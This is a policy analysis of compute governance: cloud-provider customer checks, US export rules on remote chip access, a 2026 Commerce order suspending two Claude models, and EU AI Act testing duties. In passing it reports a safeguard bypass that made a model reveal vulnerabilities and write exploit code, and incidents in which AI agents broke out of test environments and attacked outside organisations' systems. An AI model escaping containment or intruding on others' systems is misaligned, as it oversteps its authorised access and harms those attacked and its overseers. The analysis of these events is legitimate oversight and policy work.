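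As the last row of the table shows, providers can give only limited help with an evaluation mandate, because an evaluation is a small job compared with training and looks like ordinary inference on the network. Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a possible solution. The hardware keeps data encrypted even from the provider and can prove what software is running, so a developer could prove that it ran a specified test without showing anyone the model. They say this needs further research and development. Even if it worked, it would prove only that the test was run, and someone else would have to judge whether the test was demanding enough.

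### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Executive Order 14110 gave the United States its first version of these duties. It required reports from developers, and it required anyone with a computing cluster above a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report the cluster's location and capacity. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers who use compute on a frontier scale, since an American company can also build a dangerous model, and to add duties to verify and enforce.

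In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out the order's instructions on cloud providers. The rule would have required each provider to have a written procedure for identifying its foreign customers, and to make its foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report training runs by foreign customers if the resulting model could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to report training runs, but the identity checks were also based on an earlier order, from January 2021. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers.

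The federal government then turned to export law. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies based in China could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List. The warning covered certain uses and did not set a general limit on renting chips to Chinese companies.

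### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had by then found a way around the chip controls. They could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. A control from October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS's example was a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in another country. The control did not expressly cover chips sent to a Malaysian provider with Chinese customers.

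The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes this gap by basing the licence requirement on who will use the chips remotely. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

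BIS (2026) dated its press release on the rule 15 November, the Federal Register office put the text on display on the 16th, and the rule took effect when it was published on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

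The duty continues after the original sale. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. The supplier must warn the buyer of this in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, so the Chinese company can't get around the rule by hiring someone else to do the training.

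Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips, but exempts chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if certain reports are filed. The law firms disagree about who files them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the monthly reports to the American recipients, whereas Morrison Foerster assigns the reporting to the exporter or whoever transfers the chips. Chips for an American company's data centre in Singapore can therefore be exempt from the country licence, but the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies still applies.

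Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The Federal Register summary names only the five countries. The difference probably arises because the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the export-control speed scores of all the chips to which the customer has access. An H100 scores 15,840:

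12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 H100s. For B200s, which have a total processing performance of about 36,000 each, the limit is 333 chips. 757 H100s would draw about one megawatt, far too little for an inspector to spot in a satellite image.

TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in AI safety laws are totals for a whole training run. To compare the two, TPP first has to be converted into operations per second. At 16 bits per number, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips that achieve 40% of this peak perform 3 × 10^17, so the EU's threshold takes:

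10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days

| Training compute (FLOP) | Comparison | Time with 757 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2023 order's threshold for biological models | 4 days | 32 |
| 3.15 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 12 days | 102 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | 386 days | 3,250 |
| 10^26 | California's threshold, and the 2023 order's general one | 10.6 years | 32,500 |

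Training on 8-bit numbers would halve these times without using more of the TPP limit, but a developer would still need more than five years to reach 10^26. Companies don't run training for that long, since better chips and methods would make the model obsolete before it was finished. A Chinese developer would need about 43 times the licence limit to reach 10^26 in 90 days.

The export rule therefore applies to much smaller operations than the safety laws do. It also applies to inference, so a Chinese company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Singapore needs a licensed provider even if it trains nothing there. But 757 chips are enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-3 in under two weeks, or to adapt a much larger downloaded model. The limit makes it hard to compete at the frontier with rented chips but does little about dangers that require less computing power.

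The rule's coverage depends on hardware, and BIS can enforce the rule by withholding chips from providers that break it. Whether a licence is needed depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power. As with chip exports, safety testing makes no difference. BIS could make an evaluation a condition of a licence, but its stated purpose for the rule is to deny computing power to foreign military and intelligence programmes.

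### Asking for an evaluation report or proof of insurance

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers check, among other things, whether a deployed frontier system has an adequate licence or certificate, and they would let a provider turn away a customer without one. Egan and Heim's earlier proposal is similar and has developers submit audit results before a large deployment. A provider could ask for an evaluation report or an insurance policy in the same way, but the report and the policy raise different problems.

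Before training, a developer has no model to evaluate, so a cloud provider could ask only for a testing plan and perhaps the results for an earlier model. The full report becomes available later, when the developer books chips to offer the finished model to the public. To stop the developer from submitting a report on a different model, the evaluator could include in the report a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights file. The provider, or a program running in the developer's own protected environment, would then calculate the hash of the file on the servers and check that the two match.

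If the hashes match, the evaluator tested the same weights. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer that updated its model every week would need a new report every week, unless the regulator allowed minor changes. The safeguards around a model, such as filters that block certain requests, may also be separate programs that the hash doesn't cover. The provider could check that the evaluator was on an approved list and that its signature was genuine, but it would have to trust that the tests were good.

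Proof of insurance is easier to check because nobody needs access to the model. The provider would ask the insurer whether the policy is in force, how much it pays, and whether it covers this developer and this use. Building owners routinely ask contractors for certificates of insurance. The insurer could also agree to notify the provider if the policy lapses.

The hard part is deciding what the provider should do when the start-up's insurance lapses. At $5.60 per chip-hour, its 10,000 chips cost about $1.3 million a day, and stopping mid-run could waste much of what the start-up has spent. A law requiring insurance would have to specify whether the provider must stop the run at once, give notice, or only refuse the next booking.

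### Split jobs and developers with their own chips

Customers can avoid a limit that applies separately to each provider by splitting their work among several. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and stay below the export limit at every one. The 7,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 42 days at 40% of peak performance, although slow links between distant sites would make a single training run less efficient.

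The November rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share resources and balance workloads, so one training run across all ten sites would probably exceed the limit. But each provider would see only its tenth of the run. Ten separate jobs, such as running experiments or generating synthetic data, might not count as linked. Morrison Foerster identifies how capacity is added up as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments. To catch split jobs reliably, providers would have to report jobs to one authority that could add them up by ultimate owner.

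Customers who break the rules can also hide behind an intermediary. The rule covers indirect access, so a provider may need to know who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle the provider to that information. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before it ships, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

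A cloud provider is a less reliable check on a developer when the two belong to the same company or are close partners. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal computing division as a provider, so that the company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Google's data-centre staff would then report on Google's model developers. Separate records might make a false report harder to produce, but Google would still be reporting on itself, and the proposal was meant to improve on self-reporting. Close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, also weaken the check, because the provider profits if its partner's model is released on time. In both cases a regulator would need its own right to inspect the records.

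The November rule covers exports and overseas data centres, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips located in the United States. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

### Privacy

Customers have commercial as well as personal reasons to keep their computing private. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own, and a detailed record of a rival's training run could show them how much the rival is spending and when it plans to release a model. Heim and colleagues would limit routine checks to high-level information, most of which providers already have, such as the type of workload and the compute it used. This limit protects the customer's code and data, but it also prevents a provider from confirming an evaluation. A regulator that wants stronger evidence must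 either give someone access to the model or wait for confidential computing to mature.

Foreign governments also object that the largest providers are American and might have to report to the US government on customers in other countries. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could make American cloud services harder to sell abroad, especially to public bodies. They also think the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The November rule relies on pressure instead. Commerce says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls if a country tolerates evasion.

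### The provider's own liability

A provider that fails to check a customer may break export law, and one that cuts off a lawful customer by mistake may have to pay for breach of contract. The November rule's standard is "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. On its own, this standard can give providers a reason not to ask questions. BIS counters this by treating a refusal to provide information as a warning sign, and Katten goes further, advising suppliers that the law will presume they know of a prohibited use.

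Past rentals are more contentious. BIS now says the October 2023 control already prohibited supplying chips to data centres abroad for serving Chinese companies. National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. As recently as May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that, "until further notice", did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using installed chips. If a Malaysian provider relied on the earlier advice, BIS could now treat the provider's old contracts as violations.

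A provider that loses its licence could argue in court that Congress has not yet given BIS authority over rentals. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use, apparently because it thought it needed the power. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale still described it as a proposal in November.

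Mandatory checks could also expose providers to lawsuits from people harmed by a customer's model. If a law required providers to demand an evaluation report and one skipped the check, a victim could cite that failure as evidence of negligence. Some exposure is useful because it gives providers a reason to do the checks. Too much could lead them to reject small developers just because their paperwork is unusual. A legislature could limit this risk by protecting providers that check in good faith, as US law already does for banks that report suspicious transactions.

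## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models under export law

The Commerce Department applied export law to the remote use of a finished model five months before it restricted the remote use of chips. It ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

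### From launch to shutdown and back

The two models, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, were the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards. It passed some cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.

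A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to send either model to any other country or make it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

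Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago. Many customers also build Claude into their own software, so one American company's account may include requests from employees of many nationalities. The customer checks proposed for cloud providers would have identified the company but not the person making each request. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect citizenship data.

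On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organisations covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked although it had the stronger safeguards, so at this stage access depended more on who the user was than on how well the model was protected. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

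### How export law reached access to a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

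Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Either ground applies only if the model was a controlled "technology" and letting someone use it counted as exporting it.

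Under export law's "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers to questions, not the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of technology, partly because BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. BIS had also told companies, in three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software in the cloud was not an export.

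Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible but separates three things it might be controlling:

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Users who get past the safeguards |
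| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's order covered any use. The government could defend that breadth if the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, so the legal question depends partly on how well the safeguards work. It could also argue that a foreign developer might ask the model millions of questions and train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies by analogy that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

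The order restricted access by nationality because export law regulates foreigners, but nationality was a poor match for the stated danger. An American criminal could have misused the same bypass, and the order's terms would have let him keep access. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been needed to fix the problem.

No court had ruled on these arguments when the government lifted the order. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers. Because the controls ended a week later, the court may never need to decide whether access to a model is an export.

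### The testing and the disputed finding

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the model's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

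The order followed a narrower finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A cloud provider did act as a check on a developer here, but it did so by testing the model and finding a weakness that billing and usage records could not have revealed.

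Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and the company refused. Anthropic says that by 12 June it had received only spoken evidence of a minor problem. Politico, as cited by Bove, also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, Anthropic had earlier warning than the letter, although the letter's deadline was very short.

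Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same, the most important comparison for judging the risk. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration. If that is right, the order denied foreigners little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published a competing assessment.

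Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless CAISI formed it after 12 June or other officials gave more weight to the Amazon report.

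### Conditions for the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop the reported bypass. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In exchange for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company's own list of commitments is more specific:

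- Government testers get early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and joint research.
- It works with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

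Only the third commitment in the settlement involved compute. The order had no compute threshold, relied on no hardware records and withheld no chips. It worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If people had downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have switched off their copies.

The public learned of Lutnick's letters through the press, and neither letter gave a technical standard that Fable 5 had failed or later met. On 26 June he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. In the same letter, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved users.

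### Comparison with an evaluation mandate

The order and an evaluation mandate can both make access to a model depend on test results. Under a mandate, though, the developer knows beforehand that it must test, and a well-drafted mandate also defines what counts as failure.

| | The June order | A testing law with power to block release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Officials and outside testers by agreement before launch, then Amazon on its own initiative | Evaluators that the law designates or approves |
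| Standard | None published | Criteria set before the test |
| Notice | 90 minutes to comply | Duties known before release, with time to fix faults |
| Who is covered | Two named models | Every model that meets the law's definition |
| Appeal | A licence application to the department that issued the order, or a lawsuit | A procedure set out in the law |

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of the information missing from the middle column. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) requests the technical evaluations behind the order, the results for comparable models and the criteria for lifting it. It also asks whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken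 place and that "is informed" letters don't require one. His answer addresses the form of the order but not whether the act's provision on emerging technologies required more.

The government has a reasonable argument for acting quickly, because if a bypass gives attackers a powerful weapon, weeks of notice would give them time to use it. A statute could allow for this with a short emergency suspension, followed by a review against published criteria. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts, and objects that this order did not follow one. It also argues that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would set a standard that halts almost all new releases.

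Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. The scale could supply the missing standard, although companies would be writing the test that officials use to judge those companies' products.

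### OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6

The government also limited a release without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the models to officials, and the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked for a staggered release so that the government could test the models first. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and, citing a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

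OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and temporary. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it argued that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from users and security teams. It expected a broader release within weeks. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA. His distinction is useful because an evaluation can show whether a model's safeguards work, but not which 20 companies deserve it first.

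OpenAI was already working with officials on the launch before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear of a similar order does not fully explain its cooperation. That fear may be a reason for other developers to cooperate in future. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process.

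### Outside criticism

Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that this contradicted chip policy, since the government was prepared to license advanced chips for China while barring Britons from American models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Ball couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. There was reason to suspect hostility, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. However, the request to OpenAI suggests that officials had wider concerns about powerful new models.

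Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, put some of the blame on Anthropic, arguing that it had advertised how dangerous Mythos was and should not have been surprised when a government believed it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, objects more generally that export law was built to control things that cross borders and fits poorly when the model stays on an American server and only its answers travel. These critics and the law firms relied mostly on legal texts and public statements, and could not measure whether the shutdown prevented any attacks or how much it hindered the security teams that lost Mythos 5.

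### No role for liability or insurance

Liability and insurance played no visible part in the order or the settlement. The penalties Lutnick threatened were for breaking export law and would not have compensated victims of a cyberattack. Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from the reported bypass, so there was no evident victim to compensate. None of its published commitments requires it to accept liability, hold reserves or buy insurance.

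The shutdown itself caused losses. Legion said that losing access for its Canadian staff had significantly affected its business, but it sued the government to overturn the order. Liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes to others, so it would not have replaced Anthropic's own lost sales either.

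## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold that triggers testing

The European Union's AI Act sets out in advance which models developers must test and identifies them by their training compute. By contrast, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic named two models and cited no published standard. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act uses compute only to determine which models must be tested and does not let the Commission cut off a developer's chips.

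### From a training plan to a classification

Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities is classed as having systemic risk, which means it could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The model in the earlier example, with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, is over the threshold because it needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

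On 20,000 H100 chips, the run would cross the threshold on about day 20 of 117, but the developer must report it sooner. Article 52 requires notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will, and anyone planning a run of this size will know that before training starts.

In its notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A model that performs far below others of its size because its training went badly might qualify. The developer must substantiate the argument, and if the Commission rejects it, the classification stands.

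The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. SpringLex's copy of *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

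Companies that adapt someone else's model can take on duties too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, far more than most fine-tuning takes. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

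### Testing duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that arise from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
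- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025, gives the details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those who don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

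A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the time of release. The signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find qualified evaluators. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

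The developer needs no approval before releasing a model. The code requires it to test the model but lets it define, in its own framework, how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that choice, though usually after the model is available.

### The Commission's powers and their use so far

The Commission can escalate from asking questions to removing a model from the market. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers.

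| Power | When it applies | Public use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check compliance | More than 30 companies in August; follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate a model | Information is insufficient, or systemic risks need investigation | None announced |
| Request mitigation | An evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern | None announced |
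| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine the developer | Intentional or negligent breach, or refusal to cooperate | None announced |

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The Commission can also demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. A regulation on how these evaluations work has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS described an earlier draft under which the Commission could also require access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure. With that access, evaluators could check the version customers use, not just one prepared for the test.

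Article 93, which covers corrective measures, lets the Commission request compliance with the duties on documentation and on authorised representatives in the EU, but oddly doesn't mention the testing duties in Article 55. If a developer skips its evaluations, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation, or it can go straight to restricting the model. Under Article 101, it can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

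The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

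The requests followed security incidents over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

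Formal proceedings against both companies may begin in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission said on 4 December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. In any case it brought, the Commission would have to address the Act's exemption for models used in research before they reach the market. It could respond that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

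Staffing may limit how many such cases the Commission can pursue. In June the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain and other groups have also asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify what developers declare about compute and evaluation results.

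### Whether a missed test helps a victim in court

The Act's fines go to public budgets, and victims have to seek compensation under other law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for harm from a defective product. A company that supplies a model for someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

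The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several situations. A court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

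Suppose a model gives a user dangerously wrong medical advice, and its developer never ran the evaluations that Article 55 requires. The user could argue that those evaluations are a mandatory safety requirement, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health. The developer could respond that Article 55 regulates developers' conduct rather than the properties of their products, and that it is meant to address large-scale harm rather than injury to one person. No court has settled the question, but the developer's argument is strong.

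Evaluation records may help claimants more than the breach does. Article 55 requires the developer to document its adversarial testing, and a court can order it to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has made a plausible case. The directive otherwise allows developers to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, but a developer will struggle to make that argument if its own tests revealed the problem before release. This gives a careless company some reason to test less thoroughly, and the threat of a fine under the AI Act has to counteract that incentive.

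The directive would not have helped the organisations attacked during the summer, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It also does not cover harm from a product that the manufacturer has not put on the market, such as a model still in internal testing. These victims would have to sue under national negligence law. In such a case, a developer that had notified the Commission would find it difficult to claim that it had no reason to expect danger. The notification therefore gives Pistillo and colleagues' argument about compute and foreseeability a firmer basis than the compute figure alone.

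The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made these claims easier to prove. If a defendant had breached a duty of care designed to prevent the harm, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have relied on that presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

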